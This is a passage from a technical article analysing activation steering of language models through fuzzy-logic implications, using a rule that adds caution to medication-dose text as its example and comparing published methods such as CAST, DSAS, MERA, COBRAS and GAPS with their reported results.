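Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to models with 8 billion, and on twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and medicine. At each steering strength, they sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts and had another language model judge whether the concept was present. They measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text.

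The probabilities of single tokens rose and fell as predicted, and cross-entropy was U-shaped around zero and flat at large strengths. The S-shape held less consistently, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe it as "more often true than false". The exceptions came mainly from steering early layers, and the curves were less clean for harder concepts such as lying than for joy. At some strengths, punctuation became the most likely next token, so the text degenerated and the concept disappeared.

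Some departures from a steady increase came from the measurement. When a 1-billion-parameter model was steered towards evil, the judge's scores rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. A stricter prompt for the judge, with examples of related words that shouldn't count, removed most of that early rise.

The judge's leniency also favoured a rising curve, since a single related word was enough for a yes, even in a text that made no sense. Studies that score the quality of the behaviour often find that quality peaks and then declines as steering gets stronger. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested strengths from 1 to 20 and found that the expression of most personas peaked at low to moderate values, while coherence and relevance fell steadily. A few traits, mostly of format or style, benefited from stronger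 steering.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found three patterns among five traits. Autonomy and deference grew with steering strength and then collapsed. Eagerness to use tools got worse at intermediate strengths before settling into a different behaviour at high ones. For persistence and risk calibration, no strength produced the intended behaviour, and steering only made the model ask the user fewer questions.

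So the maximum strength in a rule should be below the point where the curve turns down. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates. Within that range, they suggest choosing the strength that produces the most of the concept while keeping the rise in cross-entropy within a set limit.

### The context moves the curve

A curve that rises for every prompt can still rise at different places for different prompts. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat both steering and examples in the prompt as changes to a model's belief in a concept. In their account, the log-odds of the behaviour are

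kα + b + gN^q

where N is the number of examples of the behaviour in the prompt and k, b, g and q are fitted constants. Steering adds a constant amount to the log-odds per unit of strength, so the probability of the behaviour follows an S-shaped curve. More examples shift the curve to the left.

The main tests used an 8-billion-parameter model that answered yes-or-no questions in keeping with five personas, such as a psychopathic one. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The effect was roughly linear for strengths between −1 and 1 and tapered off beyond that range. The account failed at large strengths, and it fits averages over many questions better than single answers. Steering had no clear effect on some models.

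*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) also rejects a proportional relationship between dose and response when fitting its curves. It compares settings by how far the curve shifts along the dose axis, because a ratio of slopes depends on the dose and fails when the response is near its ceiling.

A sideways shift of the response curve can give the text with the higher dose reading a less cautious answer. Suppose caution follows 1/(1 + exp(t − α)), where α is the steering strength and t is the strength at which caution reaches one half. The system sets α = 8a, where a is the dose reading. A text with a = 0.6 and t = 4 gets a caution of 0.69. A text with a = 0.8 gets only 0.35 if several blunt example answers before it raise t to 7. Raising the dose reading of either text would still increase its caution.

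### Why a linear rule can produce a threshold

Even in a single context, caution needn't follow the shape of the rule. As an illustration, let t = 4, so that caution is 1/(1 + exp(4 − α)), and let α be 8 times the gate. A proportional gate equals the dose reading a, which is what steering by violation gives under Łukasiewicz, Reichenbach and Kleene-Dienes when c is fixed at 0. This gate rises in a straight line, but caution goes from 0.08 at a = 0.2 to 0.50 at a = 0.5 and 0.92 at a = 0.8. Over half of the total increase happens between a = 0.35 and a = 0.65, so the behaviour has a threshold even though the written rule has none.

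The table repeats the calculation using each implication's required level at r = 0.9 as the gate. The last column gives the dose reading at which caution reaches one half.

| Gate | a = 0.2 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.8 | Halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Gödel | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Goguen | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
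| Reichenbach | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Kleene-Dienes | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | jump at 0.10 |

Reichenbach lowers the threshold to 0.2. Its gate is 0 at a = 0.1, 0.5 at a = 0.2 and 0.8 at a = 0.5, so caution rises from 0.02 to 0.92 over that range and barely changes afterwards. The travel article that mentions aspirin, with a dose reading of 0.2, would get as much caution as a half-medical text under a proportional gate.

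The dose-response curve also changes how sensitive a rule is to noise. The Łukasiewicz gate never changes faster than the dose reading, but caution in this example can change up to twice as fast as the reading, because the S-curve's steepest slope is 1/4 and the multiplier of 8 raises it to 2. A guarantee about the slope of an implication therefore applies only to the steering strength, and the text can still change faster.

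### Inverting the curve

In the table, the required level serves as a gate, which isn't the same as reaching it. Łukasiewicz requires caution of 0.4 at a = 0.5 and gets 0.31, while Reichenbach requires 0.8 and gets 0.92. To reach a required level c*, the system has to invert the curve and find the strength that produces that amount of caution. Here that is

α = 4 + ln(c*/(1 − c*))

which gives 3.6 for a level of 0.4 and 5.4 for a level of 0.8. The resulting caution then has the shape of the chosen implication, except that levels below the unsteered 0.018 need no push and a level of 1 is out of reach.

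This has the same form as the earlier logit formula for a caution probe, with the unsteered caution of 0.018 as the starting point. If Bigelow and colleagues' account holds and the probe tracks actual caution, starting from the current reading also corrects for any shift in the curve caused by context. The slope then has to come from measured behaviour, not from the length of the probe's direction.

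Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, inverted measured curves without assuming an S-shape. Their steering method is a learned transformation with an adjustable strength u. They scored the average expression of a trait at 13 strengths on a set of calibration questions, then fitted the closest curve that never falls, s(u). For a target score y, they used

inf{u : s(u) ≥ y}

the smallest strength that reaches the target. The definition of the required level has the same structure.

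The main test covered seven traits with targets of 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100, or 28 targets per model. On new questions, the average error was between 4.7 and 6.2 points, depending on the model. But only 14 to 22 of the 28 targets were within the range of the fitted curves. For sycophancy in one model, the four targets produced averages of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. In a smaller test with ordinary difference-of-means steering, the same procedure could reach 9 of 12 targets, with an average error of 8.2 points.

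An operator who wants to do this for caution needs several things:

- A measure of caution in the text that doesn't rely on the probe used for steering.
- A curve that rises over the range in use. A fit that never falls will average a real decline into a flat stretch and hide it.
- Separate curves for different models and behaviours, and new ones after an update. When Jin and colleagues trained one controller further, the strength for a sycophancy score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87.
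- Calibration texts that resemble the texts the system will handle, because the context can move the curve.

Even then, the target applies to the average over many answers, so a single answer can miss it. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) avoids fitting a curve by trying a coarse grid of strengths and then running a binary search until the behaviour is close enough to the target. This also relies on the behaviour increasing with strength within the search interval.

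Inversion is least reliable at the flat ends of the curve. In the example, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.6 takes 0.4 more strength, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 takes 2.4 more. A rule with a weight near 1 may therefore need strengths at which the text starts to lose coherence.

### Detecting a concept and causing it

Inverting a curve can't help if the steering direction doesn't produce the behaviour. Steering along the direction that best detects caution may not make a model more cautious, because the best directions for probing and steering can differ. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* explains why with a standard formula. Under standard assumptions, the best linear probe points along Σ⁻¹Δμ rather than Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the average activations of two classes and Σ is the covariance within them.

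For example, suppose cautious and blunt answers differ only in one coordinate, but the noise in that coordinate has a correlation of 0.8 with the noise in a second one. Then the probe direction is proportional to (1, −0.8). The second coordinate contains no information about caution and only helps the probe cancel noise, but steering along the probe direction would still change it.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separates the features a probe relies on into those the model also uses and those only the probe uses. Removing the shared features changed the model's output much more often than removing the same number of probe-only features, which altered the probe's reading but not the behaviour. A probe's reading for caution could therefore reach the required level while the answer stays blunt.

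A good probe score also does not guarantee an effect. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 did not change the behaviour, although the 0.632 score was statistically significant. Removing a direction with a score of 0.778 reduced capitulation by 4.8 percentage points. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model encodes how expert its audience is, but steering along that direction had no effect. A rule could still use such a reading as its antecedent, for instance to add more caution for lay readers.

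Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the effect of a small push into three factors that multiply together:

- Capacity is how much the push changes the model's output at all.
- Responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the current probability of words that express the concept. It is 0.5 at P = 0.5 but only 0.14 at P = 0.02.
- Alignment is the correlation between the changes in token scores and the words that express the concept.

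They measured these factors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, while low alignment could make steering suppress the concept. The best direction for promoting a concept also varied with the context, so a fixed caution vector might raise caution in one answer and lower it in another. Restricting probes to high-capacity directions improved steering by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and lowered detection accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

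Similarly, researchers usually label an autoencoder feature by the texts that activate it most, so the label describes when the feature is active, not what it causes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that features that capture patterns in the input rarely have a clear effect on the output. Discarding features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective.

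Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, give an example uncomfortably close to the dosing rule. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they found a feature that was most active when the model disclaimed having thoughts or emotions. They steered the feature in both directions and counted the answers that contained a disclaimer.

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
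|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Amplifying the "disclaimer" feature removed the disclaimers. At +500, the answers took on a contemplative, philosophical voice instead, though most were also very repetitive. If a caution feature behaved like this, a higher dose reading would produce stronger steering but a less cautious answer, even though the implication and the steering strength were both monotone.

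Not all features behave this way. Another feature in the same model has a label describing humans creating art. Raising its steering strength from −1000 to +500 increased the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary from 0% to 99%. A check of the 50 top-ranked features found no other case of the model switching to a different but coherent style, partly because strong steering had already damaged the text.

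Better labels may also close much of the gap. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features by matching their activity to the tags users gave forum posts, such as "baseball". Steering with these features usually produced the labelled topic, even when the researchers selected features without considering their effect on the output. They also chose the best strength for each feature separately, whereas an earlier benchmark with much weaker results used one strength for all features. But their labels were topics, and caution is a manner of answering, so a caution feature would still need its own test on answers about doses.

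## Do existing steering methods already behave like one of these implications?

Several published steering methods set their strength from a reading of the activations, much as the dosing rule would. Their developers chose the formulas for practical reasons and didn't derive them from fuzzy logic, so matching a method to an implication is an interpretation. An operator can still use the match to work out which of the jumps, dead zones and slopes calculated earlier to expect, and whether a method's results are evidence about the choice of implication.

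### On-off gates

CAST (conditional activation steering), from *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), uses a condition vector to represent the context that should trigger a behaviour, such as a harmful request, and a behaviour vector to represent the behaviour itself, such as refusal. According to *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), CAST measures the cosine similarity between the current activation and the condition vector, and adds the behaviour vector if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

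CAST's gate has the shape of Kleene-Dienes's required level, which is 0 until the antecedent a passes 1 − r and then jumps to r. But CAST has separate settings for threshold and strength, while r sets both the position and the height of the Kleene-Dienes jump. Moving the Kleene-Dienes cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 would therefore lower the required level from 0.5 to 0.2.

Other interpretations fit CAST equally well. Gödel's violation makes the same kind of jump when c is a constant. CAST also fits ordinary logic applied to a rounded reading. If the condition counts as wholly true or wholly false and the behaviour as wholly absent, all five implications give a violation of 1 when the condition is true and 0 when it is false. This is the simplest interpretation, and under it CAST gives no reason to prefer one implication over another.

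According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), the original implementation of CAST checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt. This prevents steering from switching on and off between tokens, but it also means CAST can't react if the model starts naming doses in answer to a prompt that didn't mention them.

An on-off gate also applies the full push when the condition reading is wrong. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that CAST scored 0% on two sets of maths problems with every model tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the maths prompts fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to solve them. A graded gate would have helped only if those readings had been close to the threshold.

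### A gate proportional to the probe reading

DSAS (dynamically scaled activation steering), the method of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, uses the probe reading itself as the gate. At each steered layer, it replaces a token's activation vector h with a mixture:

h ← (1 − a)·h + a·T(h)

Here T(h) is the vector after full steering, and a is the output of a logistic probe for that layer. If full steering adds λv, the formula becomes h ← h + aλv, so the steering strength is α = aλ.

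DSAS needs three sets of 32 sentences. Source sentences show the unwanted behaviour, target sentences show the wanted behaviour, and control sentences should stay as they are. The steering vector comes from the source and target sets, while the probe learns to tell source sentences from control sentences.

If the antecedent is held fixed, Reichenbach's slope in c is also a, so DSAS pushes exactly as a gradient step under Reichenbach would. But several other combinations give the same gate. The table shows what each implication gives for a dose reading strictly between 0 and 1 when the system has no behaviour reading (c = 0) and the rule must be fully true (r = 1).

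| Implication | Required level | Violation | Slope in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | a | 1 | 1 |
| Goguen | a | 1 | 1/a |
| Łukasiewicz | a | a | 1 |
| Reichenbach | 1 | a | a |
| Kleene-Dienes | 1 | a | 0 |

Seven of the fifteen entries equal a, and every implication has at least one such entry. Good results with DSAS therefore support scaling the steering strength with the probe reading, but not the Reichenbach implication in particular.

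What the reading means also depends on the task. In one demonstration, the source sentences were about bananas, the targets were refusals, and the controls were about other things, so the reading is only an antecedent, as in the dosing rule. Constant steering turned a fairy-tale opening about an old man into text about programming, while under DSAS the story continued normally. On a banana prompt, the sample continuations with DSAS did not mention bananas, but none was a refusal.

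When the task is to reduce toxicity, the source sentences are toxic and the other two sets aren't. The same number could then measure either the truth of the antecedent "this text is toxic" or 1 − c, the missing part of the wanted behaviour. Steering in early layers lowers the reading in later ones, so the steering weakens as it takes effect. The same happens when steering strength depends on how far the implication is violated.

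### DSAS under a fixed quality budget

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested DSAS on prompts designed to provoke toxic text and scored the outputs with a toxicity classifier. For each method, they picked the least toxic setting that raised perplexity on Wikipedia sentences by at most 5% and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by at most 3%. The table includes ITI, a method that steers along the direction of a classifier.

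| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Difference of means, constant strength | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Difference of means with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| ITI, constant strength | 16.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| MERA | 13.2% | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.8% | 3.2% | 13.8% |

DSAS reduced toxicity more than constant strength did for both steering methods on all three models. A likely reason is that sparing ordinary text allows a larger λ on toxic text within the budget.

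The gate achieved this without being very precise. On posts where people had marked the toxic words, it gave a marked token a higher reading than an unmarked token from the same post 70% to 76% of the time, depending on the model.

The researchers also added noise to the probe's training data. With enough noise, the readings settled around 0.5 and DSAS behaved like constant steering at half strength, which they regard as a safe fallback. Under the dosing rule, this fallback would add caution at half strength to every gardening text.

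One variant of DSAS avoids this by multiplying the reading by max(0, 2A − 1), where A is the probe's accuracy on held-out examples. A probe that does no better than chance then causes no steering. The product has the same form as Goguen's required level, ar, with the probe's reliability as the rule weight. The variant achieved almost the same trade-off between toxicity and quality as ordinary DSAS, but needed a larger λ.

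The CAST row is a poor test of an on-off gate against a proportional one because CAST steered different layers, used its own condition detector, and made one decision for each answer. On Gemma, it often didn't steer at all, and raising the strength has no effect on answers it doesn't steer.

### Gates that take the behaviour into account

ACT, from *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024), aims to make answers more truthful. A probe measures how truthful the current activations look, and ACT pushes harder when that reading, c, is low. ACT has no antecedent, so it behaves like a rule that always applies (a = 1). The violation of such a rule is 1 − c under all five implications, so ACT doesn't favour any of them. Without an antecedent, a version for caution would also add warnings to gardening advice that is blunt.

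MERA finds the smallest change to the activations that brings a probe's reading for the unwanted behaviour down to a chosen limit. As Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues write it, the method solves

min ‖v‖² subject to p(h + v) ≤ limit

where p is the probe's output. This amounts to a suppression rule that the system steers to its highest allowed reading, which is 1 − r under Łukasiewicz, Reichenbach and Kleene-Dienes. Activations already below the limit get no push.

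MERA is closely related to ITI, so the last three rows of the table roughly compare a calculated target with a proportional gate. DSAS had lower toxicity than MERA by about 1.4 points on each model, but over the full range of settings the two performed about equally on Gemma when quality was measured by MMLU. They differ in how they convert a probe reading into steering strength, so comparing them doesn't help in choosing between implications.

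COBRAS, the method of Dalili and colleagues, has both an antecedent-like factor and a behaviour factor. It keeps the length of the activation vector fixed and moves its direction along a curved path on a sphere. The length of the path is

T · g · s · θ

where T is a constant. As before, g weakens steering for prompts unlike the steering examples (the support gate), and s = 1/(1 + e^(2κx)) weakens it for activations that already match the wanted direction (the alignment factor). Here x is the cosine similarity between the activation and that direction, and θ is the angle between them.

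If g stands for a and s for 1 − c, their product is a(1 − c), which is Reichenbach's violation. The match is close, with two differences. First, the factor θ makes the push fade faster than it would under Reichenbach's formula. With κ = 1, raising x from 0 to 0.5 lowers s by 46% but s times θ by 64%.

The second difference is more important. The support gate doesn't measure whether a concept is present. COBRAS ranks the prompt against a set of reference prompts and computes

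g = min(1, (1 − ρ)/(1 − p))

where ρ is the share of reference prompts that lie closer to the steering examples, and p is the point at which the gate starts to close. With p = 0.9, a prompt that is less typical than 95% of the reference prompts gets g = 0.5. If every steering example is an answer about doses, g is a rough stand-in for "this text concerns doses". If the examples include cautious and blunt answers on all subjects, g could be close to 1 for a gardening question.

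Dalili and colleagues also tested the factors separately on an 8-billion-parameter model. Removing the support gate made the model worse at unrelated tasks, and removing the alignment factor made its answers less informative. They then gave four steering methods, including COBRAS, the same simple gate based on distance to the undesired examples. With the gate, all four methods kept accuracy in arithmetic and general knowledge close to unsteered levels, but their combined scores for truthful and informative answers were 1.8 to 4.5 points lower than without it. This supports giving a steering rule an antecedent, whatever its formula.

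### Switching off single components

*GAPS* extends CAST or DSAS with gates on individual components of the steering vector. One gate, fixed in advance, keeps only the components whose values clearly differ between wanted and unwanted examples. The other, the posterior gate, determines at every token whether a component's value looks unwanted and needs steering, using bell curves fitted to the two sets of examples.

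The posterior gate acts as a 1 − c factor rounded to 0 or 1. With DSAS, each component's push is therefore proportional to a(1 − c), where c is 0 or 1. For those values of c, the Łukasiewicz, Reichenbach and Kleene-Dienes implications all have the same violation.

The experiments covered toxicity and the removal of seven concepts, such as football and clouds, under a quality budget like that in the DSAS study. The toxicity columns show the share of toxic continuations. The last two columns show how often the concept appeared, as a percentage of its unsteered frequency.

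| Method | Toxicity, Gemma-3 4B | Toxicity, Qwen-3 1.7B | Concepts, Gemma-3 4B | Concepts, Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.5% | 6.4% | 100% | 100% |
| CAST | 3.7% | 3.6% | 65% | 67% |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.1% | 2.1% | 49% | 61% |
| DSAS | 3.5% | 4.1% | 68% | 66% |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.5% | 2.3% | 53% | 59% |

GAPS improved both methods in every column. The best result, 0.5%, is 24 toxic continuations out of 5,000, compared with 176 for DSAS alone. This figure is probably a little optimistic, because the researchers tuned the fixed gate's threshold on the same model and task. But neighbouring thresholds gave between 0.4% and 0.7%, so the improvement doesn't depend on one exact threshold.

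Adding only the posterior gate also improved all eight combinations of model, task and method. This is the best evidence so far that a system should check whether the wanted behaviour is already present before it steers. But the evidence comes from single components, whereas the dosing rule would use one caution reading for the whole activation vector.

### Strengths that no implication produces

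All five implications are fully true when a = 0, so none of the three conversions gives any push there. This rules out the methods that push when a = 0.

*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (Becker, Chu and Lao, 2026) draws the steering strength from a normal distribution. Its mean is 3 + 2.5s, where s is the cosine similarity between the steering vector and a vector for the concept in the prompt. A prompt with a similarity of 0 gets an average strength of 3, which is 55% of the 5.5 for a perfect match. If the steering vector added caution, this rule would add a good deal of it even to unrelated texts, such as those about gardening.

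The answer depends on what counts as a reading of 0. If the scale starts at a similarity of −1, so that a = (1 + s)/2, the mean becomes 0.5 + 5a and is nearly proportional to a. But an unrelated text would then have a dose reading of 0.5, and an operator wouldn't normally use 0.5 to mean "unrelated".

The spread of the distribution also depends on similarity. It halves from 0.9 to 0.45 as similarity rises past 0.2, because Becker and colleagues want to try a wider range of strengths when the match is weak. They sample five strengths and compare how far each one shifts the model's preference between two answers. Across their datasets, higher selected strengths didn't go with higher accuracy, which gives little support to the idea that closer matches need stronger steering.

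Learned gates are even harder to interpret as implications. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) sets the strength at each layer to w·h + b and trains w and b so that the model produces examples of the wanted behaviour. The strength has no upper limit and can be negative, but an extra penalty keeps it near the best constant strength. For single attributes, these gates beat constant steering on all nine models, by 1.3 to 21.9 points. But w·h + b isn't trained to detect a condition, so it can't serve as the antecedent of an implication.

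### How much does the shape of the gate matter?

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison of gate shapes. They trained a version of DSAS that learns the gate and the steering together, once with a sigmoid gate and once with a ReLU gate. The sigmoid is always above 0 and levels off at 1. The ReLU is 0 up to a cut-off and then rises linearly, like Łukasiewicz's required level but without an upper limit. The table shows toxicity under the same quality budget as before, using LinEAS, a steering method that rescales and shifts each component of the activation vector.

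| Gate on LinEAS | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| Sigmoid, trained separately (ordinary DSAS) | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |
| Sigmoid, trained with the steering | 6.1% | 0.9% | 14.8% |
| ReLU, trained with the steering | 5.2% | 1.6% | 12.9% |

The ReLU gate did better on both Qwen models and the sigmoid gate did better on Gemma. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate's shape, because each version learned its own gate direction and its own steering. The ReLU version could also push harder on strongly toxic tokens, since its gate has no upper limit. The researchers did only a limited search over training settings and found the results sensitive to them.

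The two sigmoid rows suggest that these other factors matter more than the gate's shape. On every model, toxicity differed more between the separately and jointly trained sigmoid gates than between the jointly trained sigmoid and ReLU gates.

The CAST and DSAS rows in *GAPS* also compare an on-off gate with a proportional one. Both methods used the same steering vector at the same layer and checked their gates at every token. DSAS did better in two of the four columns and CAST in the other two. On toxicity, the gaps were 9 and 25 continuations out of 5,000, which could easily be chance. DSAS's clear lead over CAST in the DSAS paper may therefore come more from the choice of layers and the timing of the check than from the shape of the gate. This conclusion is tentative because the two methods used different probes in *GAPS*, and the two papers used different models and prompts.

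The duration of steering may matter as much as the formula for its strength. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) applied a constant push to only the last token of the prompt, or to that token and the next four. On a 7-billion-parameter model and five tasks, they compared this with steering throughout the answer at a constant strength, a gradually falling strength, or one set by an adaptive method such as ACT. Some of the longer interventions controlled the behaviour better, but none consistently improved on the short ones in both control and general ability. The target behaviour was the same for every prompt, so they didn't test whether a gate can leave unrelated texts unchanged.

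### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have swapped one implication for another inside a steering system while keeping the probes, steering vector and layer the same. Van Krieken and colleagues swapped implications in training, where the antecedent's value could change. The steering studies change several parts at once, and most of them have no separate readings for a and c. GAVEL applies explicit rules to activations, but those rules use Boolean logic.

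The experiment wouldn't be difficult, since it needs one model, a dose probe at an early layer, a caution probe at a later one, and a steering vector that doesn't affect the dose probe. Only the formula that sets the steering strength would change between versions. Five implications and three conversions give fifteen versions, of which fourteen are distinct because Gödel and Łukasiewicz have the same slope in c when a is fixed.

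The test needs many texts with weak and moderate dose content, such as paragraphs with a known number of dosing sentences. The implications agree when both readings are 0 or 1, so prompts that are plainly about doses or gardening would show almost no difference between them. The test also needs answers with different amounts of caution before steering, because fixing c at 0 would make several formulas identical.

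The versions also have to be comparable in overall strength. Łukasiewicz never requires more caution than the other implications, so at equal maximum strength it might preserve quality better just by steering less. One solution is to tune each version's maximum strength so that they all cause the same rise in perplexity on ordinary text. A more complete one is to vary the maximum strength and compare the whole trade-off curves.

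Three baselines would help to explain any difference:

- a constant push on the last token of the prompt, to check whether the system needs a graded rule at all
- an on-off gate with a tuned cut-off
- the same set of strengths assigned to the texts at random, to separate the benefit of matching strength to content from the benefit of steering less on average

Human raters, or a judge that doesn't use the caution probe, should score the answers. The main result would be a curve of caution against dose content for each formula, along with the effect on gardening texts. If about half the answers are cautious, detecting a difference of five percentage points in that share takes about 1,600 independent answers per version. Using the same prompts for every version would probably reduce that number.

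## Do chained and combined rules still follow the written logic?

A real system would probably have many rules, and some would feed into others. For example, an operator might write:

- If the text concerns medication doses, it gives health advice.
- If it gives health advice, the reader may act on it.
- If the reader may act on it, express caution.

In classical logic, these together are equivalent to the original dosing rule. With truth degrees, the result depends on both the implication and the function used for "and".

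### Chains of rules

Suppose the system has a dosing probe but no probes for "gives health advice" or "the reader may act on it". It has to infer these degrees, so the level each rule requires becomes the input to the next rule. In the table, the chain starts from a dose reading of 1, and every rule has a weight of 0.8.

| Implication | 1 rule | 2 rules | 3 rules | 5 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
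| Gödel | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Goguen | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.512 | 0.33 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Reichenbach | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.725 |
| Kleene-Dienes | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

For the R-implications, each step applies the matching t-norm to the current degree and the rule weight r. After n rules of weight r, an initial reading a becomes min(a, r) under Gödel, arⁿ under Goguen and max(0, a − n(1 − r)) under Łukasiewicz. If caution starts at 1, keeping it at 0.8 or above after three rules requires weights of at least 0.8 under Gödel and about 0.93 under the other two.

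Chains that use Reichenbach or Kleene-Dienes barely fade here, but they can amplify weak readings. With the same weights, Reichenbach turns a dose reading of 0.3 into 0.33, then 0.4, then 0.5, while a reading of 0.25 drops to 0.2 and then 0. Kleene-Dienes raises any reading above 0.2 to 0.8 in one step. If the weights are below 0.75, a long enough Reichenbach chain reaches 0 from any starting reading.

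Fading can be appropriate. Suppose a weight of 0.8 means that a yes-or-no rule holds for 80% of dosing texts. Three such rules could fail on different fifths of the texts, leaving only 40% where the whole chain works. In that case the Łukasiewicz result is the right guarantee, and the Gödel result is too optimistic unless the failures coincide. If the weights express degrees of truth instead, this argument doesn't apply, and an operator may reasonably object to a five-step chain that produces no caution at all. A separate probe for "the reader may act on it" would help by replacing the inferred degree with a measured one.

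### Conditions with several parts

Conditions joined by "and" weaken in the same way. If a text concerns doses, addresses a patient and involves a child, each to degree 0.8, the combined condition has degree 0.8 under the minimum, 0.512 under the product and 0.4 under Łukasiewicz.

Medina Grespan, Gupta and Srikumar (2021), in *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks*, point out that a Łukasiewicz "and" of n conditions is 0 unless their average degree exceeds (n − 1)/n. This threshold is two thirds for three conditions and 0.9 for ten, so a text that meets each of three conditions to degree 0.65 would get no steering.

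The product and Łukasiewicz t-norms also count overlapping conditions twice. If an operator adds "mentions tablets" to a dosing condition and both probes give 0.8 for nearly the same reason, the combined degree drops to 0.64 with the product or 0.6 with Łukasiewicz. The minimum avoids this but depends only on the lowest reading, so readings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give the same result as three readings of 0.3.

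An operator may also write the condition in nested form, such as "if the text concerns doses, then if it addresses a patient, be cautious". All five implications give the nested and combined versions the same truth degree, provided that "and" is the t-norm from which the implication was built. With a different t-norm, the two versions are no longer equivalent. For example, with both conditions at 0.8 and caution at 0.4, the Łukasiewicz implication gives the nested rule a degree of 0.8. If "and" is the minimum, the combined rule has a degree of 0.6, so at a rule weight of 0.7 the nested rule passes and the combined rule fails.

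### Transitivity

Someone checking a system might know how true "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" are, and want to draw a conclusion about "if A, then C". For an R-implication I and its t-norm T,

T(I(a, b), I(b, c)) ≤ I(a, c)

so the third rule is at least as true as the first two combined. This follows from residuation. Combining a with I(a, b) gives at most b, and combining b with I(b, c) gives at most c. Combining a with both implications therefore also gives at most c, which is exactly the condition for the inequality to hold.

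Reichenbach doesn't have this guarantee when rules are combined with the product. Suppose a text is wholly about doses (a = 1), the reader may act on it to degree 0.5 (b = 0.5), and the answer shows no caution (c = 0). The rules "if doses, the reader may act" and "if the reader may act, be cautious" are each true to degree 0.5, so their product is 0.25, but "if doses, be cautious" is wholly false. Kleene-Dienes with the minimum does worse, because the same two rules combine to 0.5.

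The checker can avoid this problem by adding up violations. Under all five implications, the violation of "if A, then C" is never more than the sum of the violations of the two linking rules. In the example, two violations of 0.5 add up to 1, which allows for a total failure. Adding violations is equivalent to combining the rules' truth degrees with the Łukasiewicz t-norm, whichever implication the rules use. The bound still holds for long chains, but it is loose.

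### Rules that conflict

Suppose the operator adds "if the user is a clinician, do not express caution". Let b be the clinician reading, and let "not cautious" have degree 1 − c. The dosing rule sets a minimum level of caution and the clinician rule sets a maximum. The table gives both limits for a = 0.6, b = 0.5 and a weight of 0.9 for each rule.

| Implication | Lowest caution allowed | Highest caution allowed |
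|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Goguen | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Reichenbach | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Kleene-Dienes | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Only Goguen and Łukasiewicz allow a level of caution that satisfies both rules. At a weight of 1, both rules can hold under the R-implications as long as a + b is at most 1, but under Reichenbach and Kleene-Dienes they conflict whenever both readings are above 0, which is always the case with a logistic probe.

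If a system steers to the required level, it needs a way to decide which rule takes priority. Otherwise the result may depend on which rule it applies last. If it steers by violation, the two pushes partly cancel, which is smoother but can hide the conflict. With a = b = 0.9, the Łukasiewicz pushes cancel at c = 0.5, so the steering strength is 0, the same as if both rules were fully true, although each is true only to degree 0.6. The system should therefore record the violation of each rule as well as the total push.

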